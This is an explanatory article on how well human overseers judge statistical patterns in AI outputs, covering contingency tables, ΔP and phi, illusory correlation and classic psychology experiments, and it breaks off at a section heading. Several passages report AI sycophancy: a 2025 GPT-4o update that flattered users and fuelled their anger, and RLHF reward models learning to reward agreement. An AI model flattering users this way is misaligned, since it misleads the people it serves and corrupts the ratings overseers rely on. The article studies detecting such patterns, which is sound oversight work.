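# How Well Human Overseers Judge Statistical Relationships in AI Outputs

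## What overseers judge and how a statistical relationship is measured

An overseer is a person who rates, audits or reviews an AI system's outputs, training data or behaviour. Overseers often judge one item at a time, such as whether an answer is accurate, safe or useful, and most of what they need is on the screen. Other questions concern patterns, such as whether a chatbot flatters people whenever they state an opinion, whether a set of training photographs pairs one race with unhappy faces, or whether a diagnostic model calls a knee arthritic because of the hospital that took the X-ray. A single output can't answer these questions, so the overseer has to judge covariation, the degree to which two features vary together across cases. Psychologists have reported since the 1960s that people often do this badly, in fairly predictable ways.

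A system can do well when its outputs are judged one at a time and still have a bad pattern across them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small number of users had tried the new version before the launch and seemed to like it, and that the company's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, so nobody had a measurement of it to weigh against the users' approval. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer, but checking whether people tended to like the answers that agreed with them requires looking at all the ratings together.

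The opposite mistake is to treat a single case as a rule. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, studied a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They used an explanation method, a technique for showing what a trained model's output depended on, to score each word's contribution to the verdict. In one sentence "memorable" scored 0.48, the highest of any word, which could suggest that the model relies heavily on strongly positive words in general. The researchers expressed this as a rule that any word more positive than "memorable" scores between 0.48 and 1, and found that it held 3.1% of the time in the rest of the text. To get a rule that held 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, from which an overseer learns very little.

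### Four oversight tasks

The most familiar task that calls for this kind of judgment is choosing between responses. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The resulting records are called preference data. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative. Both answers may be wrong. The labeller also judges one comparison at a time, and the form has no place to record patterns across comparisons, such as a tendency to pick answers that agree with the labeller.

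Inspecting training data means looking at the examples a model learned from. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments with 769 people and a prototype system that recognises emotions in faces. In some versions, every face showing an unhappy emotion in the training data belonged to a Black person. Each photograph in such a set can be labelled correctly. The fault is the correlation between race and label across the whole set, so a person won't find it by checking the photographs one by one for errors.

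In shortcut-hunting, the overseer gets a finished model and tries to work out what it relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays. To study how people handle this kind of problem, they asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. They warned one group about possible misleading signals but not the other.

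The newest task is reviewing statistical findings that an AI reports. AI agents can now choose the variables, fit the models and write up the result for a dollar or two, so the relationship has already been measured when the reviewer sees it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave reviewers with PhD-level statistical training the research question, a description of the dataset and a summary of one analysis, covering its outcome, sample, control variables and model. The reviewers had to say whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. They did not see the other 99 analyses that the agent had tried before it picked one to report.

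### Counting the cases

When two features can each be present or absent, every case falls into one of four groups, and a two-by-two table of the number of cases in each group is called a contingency table. For example, an overseer might collect 200 chatbot answers, mark each as flattering or plain, and note whether the user rated it helpful.

| | Helpful | Not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 90 (a) | 30 (b) | 120 |
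| Plain | 60 (c) | 20 (d) | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The letters are the usual names of the cells: a for both features, b for the first only, c for the second only, d for neither. Whether flattery and helpfulness go together depends on a comparison of two rates, and the standard measure of the difference is ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = a/(a+b) − c/(c+d)

ΔP is the rate of the outcome when the feature is present minus its rate when the feature is absent. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the outcome is equally common with and without the feature. In the example, users rated 90 of 120 flattering answers helpful (75%) and 60 of 80 plain answers helpful (also 75%), so ΔP is 0.

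The largest cell in the table is cell a, with 90 answers, because this chatbot flatters often (120 of 200 answers) and its users rate most answers helpful (150 of 200). If flattery and ratings were unrelated, the expected count would be 120 × 150 / 200, which is exactly 90. Most people who glance at the table will notice this cell, and it can look like strong evidence that flattery improves ratings, but the count alone doesn't show even the direction of a relationship. If 76 of the 80 plain answers had been rated helpful, cell a would still be 90 and still be the largest, but ΔP would be −0.20, meaning that flattery went with worse ratings.

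So all four cells matter, including the one for cases where neither event occurred. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, in *Illusory Correlation*, illustrate this with the belief that a full moon brings crime. Testing it requires counting the full-moon nights with and without crime, and the other nights with and without crime. People tend to dwell on the full-moon nights with crime, and this is one source of illusory correlation. The term means seeing a relationship that isn't in the data, or seeing one as stronger than it is or as reversed.

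A second measure, the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)]

For the 200 answers, the numerator of phi is 90 × 20 − 30 × 60 = 0, so phi is also 0. Phi is zero whenever ΔP is, and otherwise the two have the same sign but usually different sizes. ΔP is a one-way measure, as *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains. It gives the change in the probability of one feature when the other is present rather than absent, while phi is the same whichever feature comes first.

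Suppose instead that users rate 102 of the 120 flattering answers helpful (85%) and 48 of the 80 plain ones (60%). ΔP from flattery to rating is then 0.25. In the other direction, 68% of the helpful answers are flattering, compared with 36% of the unhelpful ones, so ΔP from rating to flattery is 0.32. Phi is the geometric mean of the two, 0.28. The first ΔP is the right measure for an overseer who wants to know what difference flattery makes to ratings. Phi suits someone who needs one symmetrical number, for example to rank many pairs of features by how closely they go together.

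Both measures describe only the cases in the table. If flattery had no bearing on ratings, chance would still produce a ΔP between about −0.12 and 0.12 in 95 out of 100 samples with 120 flattering answers, 80 plain answers and an overall rate of 75%. An overseer who counts carefully and finds a gap of five points therefore has very little evidence of a relationship, and one who relies on an impression from reading thirty answers has even less.

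### Confounds, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A ΔP of 0.25 would mean that flattering answers get better ratings, but not necessarily because of the flattery. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated*, state that ΔP can be read as the effect of a cause only if everything else that could produce the outcome stays constant whether the cause is present or absent. A confound, which is a third variable linked to both features, breaks that condition and can create, hide or reverse the relationship between them. If the chatbot flatters mainly when the question is easy, and easy questions get good answers anyway, the table will show a relationship between flattery and ratings that flattery did not cause.

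In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises by coincidence or from an outside variable. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the problem in machine learning, introduces it in roughly this way. For people who build and check models, a slightly narrower definition is useful, in which the relationship holds in the training data but not for the reason that matters to the task. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) repeats the stock example of a program that distinguishes cows from camels. Cows are mostly photographed on grass and camels on sand, so the colour of the ground predicts the label quite well, but it gives the wrong label for a cow in a desert.

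A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation instead of the intended feature. Bell and Wang's example comes from a 2018 study of pneumonia detection at three American hospitals. Radiology technicians put a small metal token in the corner of each X-ray, and its position varied slightly between hospitals. The model learned to detect the token and used it to predict disease.

A spurious correlation in the data is different from a shortcut in the model, and finding one does not prove the other. A model may ignore a coincidence in its training set. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested reliance directly. They took images that lacked the hospital tag and that the model did not already assign to the class associated with the tag, pasted the tag in, and measured the share that the model switched to that class. They called a model spurious if the share was above 0.85 and normal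 if it was below 0.1. This share is itself a ΔP, since the rate before pasting is zero by design. It is an unusually clean measure because the same images appear with and without the tag, which rules out confounding. However, the test requires someone to suspect the tag first.

### How people's choices shape a model

Preference data shape the finished chatbot through a second model, called a reward model. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's choices between its answers, and train the reward model on those choices to give higher scores to the sort of response people preferred. Then the chatbot answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert calls this the basic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In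 practice developers combine several signals; OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among others, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. The reward model matters for oversight because it stands in for the labellers, scoring far more answers than they could read. If the answers they chose tended to agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement itself highly, even if no labeller noticed rewarding it. This is a shortcut in the same sense as the X-ray token. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when further training then strengthens sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it is wrong.

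### Noticing, estimating and interpreting

"Can people judge relationships in AI outputs?" is really three questions, and the experiments do not all ask the same one.

In practice, the overseer first has to notice, among many possible pairs, that race and emotion, or the tag and the diagnosis, are worth checking. This was difficult in the facial-expression experiments, where, according to the Bellisario College of Communications at Penn State, the training images paired certain emotions with one race more often than with the rest. It was also difficult for the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues did not warn, while the warning helped the other group.

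Estimating strength is a different skill, and most of the laboratory work in psychology concerns it. Participants in those studies know in advance which two things to compare. In *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025) told people they would judge whether a substance cures headaches, then gave them 32 fictitious patients in cells of 18, 6, 6 and 2. The recovery rate is 75% with or without the substance, just as in the table of flattering answers. People who saw the patients one at a time rated the substance's effectiveness at 59 out of 100 on average. This shows that people can estimate a relationship badly even when they know which two things to compare, but it doesn't show how well a trained auditor would do with chatbot transcripts.

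Interpreting a relationship means deciding whether it is spurious, and even a perfect estimate may be no help with that. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents the same survey data but opposite views on immigration. Two of the agents obtained essentially identical negative estimates of how immigration affects support for the welfare state. One took the estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

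Some of this difficulty comes from not knowing the causes, which more data or a better experiment could reveal. But Bell and Wang argue that part of it is not statistical. They reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 4% relied on a causal definition. The rest mostly objected to a correlation because it failed to carry over to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), caused social or ethical harm (28%) or was not something a human would use (18%), with some papers giving more than one reason. Bell and Wang use tides to show that whether a correlation is judged spurious can depend on what it is used for. The range of the tide is correlated with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. Someone who only wants to predict the tide could still do so fairly well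 with a light meter.

Flattery has the same ambiguity. Agreeing with a user who is right is a correct answer, and Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's belief is false. An overseer who finds that agreeable answers get high ratings must therefore also find out how often the users were right, which can't be worked out from the four cells. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about medical images, where judging a signal to be spurious takes domain expertise. A radiologist can see immediately that a hospital tag has no bearing on arthritis, but only if someone has pointed out that the model is using the tag.

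## How people estimate a relationship from individual cases

Suppose an overseer reads a few dozen conversations to test her suspicion that a chatbot's flattery earns it better ratings. She knows which two features to compare, but she sees the conversations one at a time, without a summary table. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, divides a judgment like this into steps. A person takes in each case, remembers it, recalls the cases when judging, sorts them into something like the four cells of a contingency table, and turns the result into an estimate. A list of all the cases removes the need to remember them, and a completed table leaves only the estimate to make.

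Nearly all the evidence about these steps comes from laboratory tasks with imaginary patients, push-buttons and invented groups of people. None of it involves AI, and most of the participants were students, but there is some reason to expect overseers of AI to make the same errors. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) report in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that biases in judgment shrink only slightly, if at all, when experimenters raise the stakes by orders of magnitude. Experiments that last days or weeks also often give the same broad results as a single session.

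Cases seldom come labelled, so people have to decide how to classify them. Readers may disagree, for example, about whether an answer that opens with "great question" is flattery. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020), in *Are the symptoms really remitting*, tested how ambiguous cases affect the final estimate. They showed 100 psychology students records of patients who had or had not taken a made-up medicine, each with a picture of a tissue sample. Mostly healthy cells meant the patient had recovered and mostly diseased cells meant the patient had not, but some samples were exactly half healthy and half diseased. In the clear cases, half the patients recovered whether or not they had taken the medicine. Students who classified more of the ambiguous samples as recoveries judged the medicine more effective. In a second experiment, how people classified the ambiguous samples depended on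 the overall relationship between the medicine and recovery, so people seem to learn how to classify ambiguous cases as they go.

### Symptom cards and score lights

Smedslund (1963) ran one of the first experiments on the later steps. He gave nurses 100 cards, each with a letter from A to E standing for a symptom and a letter from F to J standing for a diagnosis. The nurses looked through the pack once, concentrating on A and F, and then said whether A was a useful sign of F. He repeated this with five distributions of cases. The nurses' answers were unrelated to the actual contingency, but the more often A and F appeared on the same card, the more nurses saw a connection. In a second experiment, he let people keep the list of cases in front of them, and they did no better. Smedslund concluded that adults without statistical training have no adequate concept of correlation and tend to rely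 entirely on cell a, the cases where both features are present.

That conclusion is too strong, although it went into the textbooks. Beyth-Marom points out that Smedslund asked the nurses only how useful A was for diagnosing F, which directed their attention to cell a, and that they may simply have followed his instructions. In *‘Attentional Bias’ in correlation judgments*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Hollingsworth and Murphy (1998) found that the original data did not support the conclusion and ran the main experiment again. Their participants clearly distinguished between sets of cases that had the same number in cell a but different correlations, which they could not have done by looking only at cell a. They overestimated the number of joint cases in two of the five sets.

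Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, had participants produce the cases themselves. On each of 60 trials, a person pressed one of two buttons, then a light showed either "score" or "no score". One group had to score as often as possible. After each problem, they rated from 0 to 100 how much control their choice of button had over the outcome. The instructions defined control as the ability to produce either outcome at will and stated that the right answer might be zero. The table gives the median ratings of the ten people who pressed the buttons under these instructions.

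| Problem | Chance of scoring, one button | Chance of scoring, other button | ΔP | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| C | 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| X | 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| Y | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

People rated their control higher in problem B, where the buttons had no effect, than in problem Y, where the choice of button made a difference of 60 percentage points. Their ratings rose with the number of successes. Across all participants, including a second group that tried to produce a circle or a square on demand, the correlation between rating and successes was 0.70. When Jenkins and Ward held successes constant, the correlation between rating and actual contingency averaged 0.13 and was never statistically significant.

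Jenkins and Ward also tested several obvious explanations for the error. People who only watched someone else press the buttons gave much the same ratings, so the error did not come from the player's involvement. Half the participants kept written records, but their ratings followed successes just as closely as the others' did. In a second experiment, 32 students rated their control as before and answered extra questions to test whether they understood their influence better than their ratings suggested. Half of them were asked how often they could produce one outcome in another 60 trials, and then how often they could produce the other. Their estimates were erratic and bore no relation to the true ΔP or to their own ratings of control. In a third experiment, showing people examples of zero control and strong control beforehand didn't make them more accurate.

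### Weighting and combining the four cells

Later researchers tried to work out how much each cell contributes to a judgment. Some asked people which cells mattered, some compared people's ratings with the cell counts, and some built sets of tables on which different strategies would give different answers. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, summarise the finding that cell a has the most influence and cell d, where both features are absent, has the least. Cells b and c fall in between and are sometimes about equal to each other. Even participants who said all four cells were equally important gave more weight to cell a in their ratings.

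A person also needs a rule for combining the cells. The earlier table of 200 chatbot answers, with 90, 30, 60 and 20 in cells a to d, shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | Result for the 200 answers | Apparent relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Count cell a | 90, the largest cell | Strong |
| Compare a with b | 90 against 30 | Strong |
| Compare a + d with b + c | 110 against 90 | Weak |
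| Compare the two rates (ΔP) | 75% against 75% | None |

People use all of these rules. Beyth-Marom reports figures from an experiment by Shaklee and Tucker, who gave participants finished tables and inferred each person's rule from the pattern of answers. When the question asked how likely an outcome was under each of two conditions, 42% compared the rates correctly, about 35% compared a + d with b + c, and 13% compared a with b. When the question did not state this comparison, only 23% compared the rates correctly.

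People may misjudge relationships partly because they misunderstand the word "relationship". Beyth-Marom asked 273 volunteers to choose among five interpretations of the statement that a strong relationship exists between two things. Only about one in eight chose the correct one, a comparison of two rates. When both features were either present or absent, like a symptom and a disease, about a third chose a narrow reading that ignored the cases without the symptom or those without the disease. Fewer than 6% did so when each feature had two named values, such as dark or light skin and high or low temperature. Most features that overseers look for, such as flattery, a hospital tag or a refusal, are either present or absent, the kind for which narrow readings were more common.

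Comparing a + d with b + c looks reasonable, because it sets the cases that fit a positive relationship against the cases that don't. Jenkins and Ward explain why it can fail with a table of 8, 2, 4 and 1. Nine cases fit and six don't, yet the two rates are both 80%. The rule is safe only when at least one of the features is present in exactly half the cases. For two unrelated features, the size of the error is easy to calculate:

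(a + d) − (b + c) = N(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Here N is the number of cases, and p and q are the shares that have the first and second feature. For the chatbot, p is 0.6 and q is 0.75, which gives 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20, the gap between 110 and 90 in the table. The rule makes unrelated features look positively related when both are common or both are rare, and negatively related when one is common and the other rare. An overseer who sampled 100 flattering and 100 plain answers would at least get the direction right with this rule.

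It can't be the whole explanation, though. In problem A of the button experiment, people reported some control even though the score light came on half the time, which made fitting and non-fitting cases equally common apart from chance variation.

### Frequent outcomes and frequent causes

Problems A, B and C differ only in how often people scored. With ΔP fixed at zero, the median rating rose from 0 to 20 to 72.5 as the number of scores rose from 8 to 30 to 48 out of 60. Psychologists call this the outcome-density effect. Many experiments have reproduced it, including Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues' repeat of Smedslund's study, in which judgments of a zero correlation depended on how common the disease was.

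People differ in how strongly they show this effect. Blanco and colleagues review evidence that people with mild dysphoria (low mood) are less prone to it and that believers in the paranormal can be more prone. Expectations also matter, because a recovery rate of 60% looks high to someone who expected 30% and low to someone who expected 90%. The effect is similar in size when the outcome is a number on a scale, such as a patient's health level, which is closer to a five-point rating than to a light that is either on or off.

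A frequent cause raises the estimate in much the same way, which psychologists call the cue-density effect. Suppose that users rate 75% of a chatbot's answers helpful, whether or not the answers are flattering. If 40 of 200 answers are flattering, cell a contains 30 answers, and if 160 are flattering, it contains 120. ΔP is zero in both cases, but in the second an overseer has four times as many examples of flattery followed by a good rating. In the headache experiment by Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, where people gave a useless substance 59 out of 100, the cause and the outcome were both common: 24 of the 32 patients took the substance and 24 recovered. Both are also common when a chatbot flatters most of its users and gets mostly good ratings.

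### Rare groups and rare behaviour

The best-known example of illusory correlation involves rare features. In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read short statements about members of two invented groups. The larger group had 18 statements describing good behaviour and 8 describing bad behaviour, and the smaller had 9 and 4. The share of good behaviour was 69% in both, so group and behaviour were unrelated. *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello and Watts, 2019) converted participants' answers into probabilities of good behaviour, which came to 66% for the larger group and 56% for the smaller one, an error of about ten percentage points in favour of the larger group.

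When Hamilton and Gifford made good behaviour rarer than bad, people associated the smaller group with good behaviour. The effect therefore doesn't require hostility towards small groups, and other researchers have found it with shapes and colours. Social psychologists connect the finding with stereotypes because bad behaviour is usually rarer than good, and people meet members of minorities less often. An auditor who reads transcripts to find out whether a chatbot is rude to speakers of an uncommon dialect is in the same situation, because she sees few such speakers and few rude answers.

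Stricter tests have not supported Hamilton and Gifford's explanation that people overestimate how often two rare things occur together because those cases draw more attention and are remembered better. Early experiments had seemed to confirm it, because people recalled more of the doubly rare cases. Bott (2020), in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference*, reviews tests that separate true memories from guesses. Participants had to recognise the statements they had read and say which group each belonged to. They were no better at remembering the group when a bad statement concerned the smaller group. When they couldn't remember, they guessed in line with the association they already believed in, and this produced the bias. In other experiments, people inferred the association even when the material left out the doubly rare case, which better memory for such cases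 cannot explain.

### Matching base rates

A more general explanation is that people often infer a relationship from how common each feature is on its own (its base rate), without using the pairings. They assume that common features occur together and that rare features do too. Psychologists call a relationship inferred this way a pseudocontingency.

In *Pseudocontingencies*, Vogel, Ingendahl and McCaughey (2022) describe an experiment that gave people little information except base rates. Fifty participants read about four diseases with twelve patients each. One list showed which of two medicines each patient received, and a later list showed each patient's outcome. Codes such as XHHOI3798V identified the patients, so participants could in theory have matched the lists, but hardly anyone could have done so from memory. The full counts for one of the diseases were as follows.

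| | Improved | Got worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine X | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Medicine Y | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

For one disease, medicine X and improvement were both common. X was the worse medicine, with a recovery rate of 67% against 100% for Y, so the true difference in recovery rates (ΔP) was −0.33, but participants estimated it at +0.12. For another disease, where X and improvement were both rare, the true difference was again −0.33 and participants estimated it at +0.18. Neither estimate is large, but participants judged the relationship to be more positive for the diseases where the base rates matched than for the two where they didn't, when it was actually less positive.

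The totals in the table limit what the relationship can be. With nine patients on X and nine recoveries, between six and nine patients on X must have recovered, so ΔP can be anything from −0.33 to 1. An overseer who reads on one dashboard that 75% of answers are flattering, and on another that 75% of ratings are good, can narrow the relationship only to this same range. Pseudocontingencies also occur when people see the features together. In experiments Bott describes, people who saw them together still relied on the base rates, even when the real relationship ran in the opposite direction. People were considerably less likely to choose wrongly when they could decide which cases to look at.

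### When extra weight on cell a is reasonable

McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that the standard way of marking these answers is wrong. Experimenters treat the task as description, where the right answer is a summary of the cases shown, such as ΔP or phi. On McKenzie and Mikkelsen's account, participants instead use the cases to infer whether two things are related in the wider world, and for that inference the cells needn't count equally.

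The argument uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a case under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio well above 1 is strong evidence for the first hypothesis, a ratio well below 1 is strong evidence against it, and a ratio near 1 is almost no evidence either way. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of cases, and the two hypotheses are that they are moderately related (phi of 0.5) or unrelated. If they are unrelated, both occur together in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. A phi of 0.5 raises the proportion of cases with both features and the proportion with neither by 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045 each, and lowers the proportion with only the first feature and the proportion with only the second by the same amount each.

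| Case | Probability if related | Probability if unrelated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (both) | 0.055 | 0.01 | 5.5 |
| b (first only) | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| c (second only) | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| d (neither) | 0.855 | 0.81 | 1.06 |

One case with both features is strong evidence of a relationship, and one with neither is almost no evidence, because such cases are common whether or not the features are related. People's judgments rank the two kinds of case in the same order. Phi also changes more when a case with both features is added. In a table with 1 case that has both features, 9 that have only the first, 9 that have only the second and 81 that have neither, phi is 0. Adding one case with both features raises it to 0.08, and adding one with neither raises it to only 0.001.

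Cell a (both features present) is more informative than cell d (both absent) whenever the two features' base rates add up to less than 1. McKenzie and Mikkelsen think this holds for most things people have words for, since most objects aren't red and most people don't have a fever. People would learn from a lifetime of such features to pay attention to joint presence, and they would keep the habit in laboratory tasks where the features are meaningless letters.

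If this account is right, people should switch to cell d when absence is the rare state, which a simple bias towards cell a does not predict. McKenzie and Mikkelsen first tried to teach 160 students that a genotype and a personality trait were each present in either 10% or 90% of people. They then asked which was stronger evidence of a relationship, a person with both (cell a) or a person with neither (cell d). When presence was rare, 16% chose the person with neither, and when absence was rare, 39% did. The shift was in the predicted direction, but most students still chose the person with both.

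The second experiment, with 306 students, used features whose frequency people already knew. Some students read school records listing whether each pupil was emotionally disturbed and had dropped out, and others read records listing whether each pupil was emotionally healthy and had graduated. A disturbed pupil who dropped out is a yes/yes case in the first format and a no/no case in the second, but most students in both groups picked that pupil as the stronger evidence. They made similar choices between two tables of nine pupils that have the same phi. One table had six yes/yes cases, the other had six no/no cases, and both had one pupil in each remaining cell. With abstract genotypes and personality types, students mostly chose whatever was labeled yes/yes.

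This is good evidence that people respond to rarity, and that part of what looked like a mistake is a sensible habit. But relying on cell a is not always justified. In the flattery example the base rates are 60% and 75%, which add up to 1.35. The same calculation, again with a phi of 0.5, gives likelihood ratios of 1.24 for a flattering answer rated helpful (cell a), 0.29 for a flattering answer rated unhelpful, 0.65 for a plain answer rated helpful and 2.06 for a plain answer rated unhelpful. Cell a is now the least informative of the four, so an overseer who collects examples of successful flattery from this chatbot is gathering the weakest evidence by the Bayesian standard as well as the descriptive one.

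The account also does not easily explain the outcome-density effect. A success is weaker evidence when successes are common, and participants in the button experiment had seen how common they were over 60 trials, yet their ratings went up. McKenzie and Mikkelsen claim only that people take rarity and prior beliefs into account in roughly the right direction, and they accept that using prior beliefs is generally agreed to be a mistake in some settings, such as a courtroom. It is plausibly also a mistake in an audit that has to report what happened in a fixed set of transcripts.

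### Small samples and rational estimates

Costello and Watts defend the participants in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment in a similar way. The experimenters assumed that because 69% of the statements about each group were good, participants should conclude that the groups behave equally well. But the participants had learned that the statements were random samples, and they were asked about the groups as a whole. A sample's proportion is not the best estimate of the population's proportion.

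An extreme case makes this clear. If something occurs in none of 2 cases from one population and none of 20 from another, nobody should conclude that it is equally rare in both. A population where it occurs a quarter of the time would produce the first sample 56% of the time and the second only 0.3% of the time. With no other information, the best estimate follows a formula known as the Rule of Succession:

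estimated probability = (K + 1) / (N + 2)

The rule estimates the population rate as (K + 1) / (N + 2), where K is the number of times the feature occurred and N is the sample size. Costello and Watts confirm the rule with a simulation. They pick a population rate at random, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then draw a sample and record it with the rate. Over many rounds, the average rate behind samples with K occurrences matches the formula. The formula pulls estimates towards one half, more strongly when the sample is small. For 0 out of 2 the estimate is 25%, and for 0 out of 20 it is about 5%.

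Applied to the two groups, the rule gives 19/28, or 68%, for good behaviour in the larger group, and 10/15, or 67%, in the smaller one. So a rational person should think slightly worse of the smaller group, and the direction of the "illusion" is correct. But the rule justifies a gap of only about one percentage point, and the participants' gap was ten. Costello and Watts build the rule into a model of noisy reasoning, but any part of the gap that comes from noise is not rational estimation.

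The rule explains the other distortions less well. If someone presses each button 30 times and scores 24 times with each, it gives 78% for both, so it doesn't explain why they would believe they had control. It also doesn't explain pseudocontingencies that contradict the data. For the disease in the table above, it gives a recovery rate of 64% with medicine X and 80% with medicine Y, which still favours Y. Bott therefore rejects the rule as a general account and proposes the Bayesian Marginal Model, in which people start with beliefs about the four cells and update them using only the base rates.

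The twelve patients show why guessing from matching base rates could be sensible. Given the totals, only four tables are possible, with ΔP values of −0.33, 0.11, 0.56 and 1. Someone who considered them equally likely would expect an average ΔP of 0.33 and could reasonably guess that X works. But that guess depends on treating the tables as equally likely. If medicine and recovery were paired at random, the tables near zero would be more likely, and the average would be exactly 0. Matching base rates are therefore a fair basis for a guess only if relationships are common, and they are a poor substitute for the pairings when an overseer can get them.

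### How closely people track ΔP

Despite these errors, people can detect real differences in contingency. *Rating Causal Relations* (1993) reports three experiments in which 150 students tapped a telegraph key and then rated how far the tapping caused or prevented a brief flash of a lamp. Their ratings were close to the programmed contingencies. Vogel and colleagues, whose own experiment is about a failure, say there is ample evidence that people can estimate contingencies very accurately when they see the paired cases.

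It isn't clear why Jenkins and Ward found no such sensitivity, but the wording of their question may be one reason. Beyth-Marom notes that people did fairly well in a later study whose instructions used over 300 words to explain what "control" meant. Jenkins and Ward suspected that some of their participants took the word to mean getting what you want. Participants' button presses also showed more learning than their ratings did. In problem Y, which had the largest real difference, people trying to score pressed the better button on about 45 of the 60 trials, compared with 30 expected by chance.

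A person can be sensitive to ΔP and still show the outcome-density effect. Their ratings may rise steadily as the true relationship gets stronger, yet be well above zero when there is no relationship, which is where Blanco and colleagues say the bias is most evident. Such an overseer could correctly rank several chatbots by how much their flattery helps them, and still report that flattery helps a chatbot for which it makes no difference.

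## How prior beliefs and third variables change the estimate

Psychologists often use made-up medicines and meaningless symptoms so that participants have no prior opinion about the answer, but overseers usually have one. Someone who audits a chatbot for flattery has probably read that chatbots flatter people, and may have chosen the topic for that reason. The best-known evidence on how such expectations affect judgment comes from psychological testing, where professionals with years of real cases still believed in signs that didn't indicate what they were supposed to.

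### Signs that clinicians expected to see

In the 1960s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician asks someone to draw a man, a woman and themselves, and looks for signs of personality in the drawings. Watts and colleagues report that when the Chapmans asked clinicians which features went with which symptoms, 91% said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head was a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such relationships.

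The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two symptoms of the person who had supposedly made it, such as suspicion of other people or worry about his manliness. They paired the drawings and symptoms so that no feature was correlated with any symptom. The students still reported much the same pairs as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes with suspicion and broad shoulders with worry about manliness. The students had no clinical experience and the drawings didn't support these pairs, so the pairs must have come from associations that most people share. The clinicians may have got theirs the same way, even if they believed they had learned them from patients.

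A second study, in 1969, used the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The Chapmans asked clinicians which responses indicated homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Most clinicians named responses with an obvious verbal link to homosexuality, such as feminine clothing or genitals. Students shown responses randomly paired with statements about the patients reported the same signs.

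This study also tested whether a false belief can hide a true relationship. Earlier research had found a few responses that really were more common among gay men, such as seeing a monstrous or threatening figure in one particular blot. These responses have no obvious connection with sexuality, and few clinicians named them. Even when the Chapmans built a real relationship with these responses into the materials, the students mostly missed it and kept reporting the obvious signs.

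Other researchers have found the same kind of error with different tests. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) randomly paired handwriting samples with invented personality profiles, and people who knew nothing about handwriting analysis still saw connections between them. Watts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dowling and Graham that used scale names from a standard personality questionnaire, such as "Depression". The researchers paired the names with ten statements about behaviour so that each statement appeared equally often with each name. Undergraduates saw a connection for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine. Comparing two groups of students can't establish that the course caused the difference, but the training clearly didn't prevent the error.

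Fear can have a similar effect. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women slides of mushrooms, flowers, and either snakes or spiders, each followed by a shock, a tone or nothing. A shock followed each kind of slide equally often. Women with a strong fear of snakes or spiders overestimated how often a shock followed the feared animal, and they gave higher estimates than women with little fear.

### Relationships that nobody expects

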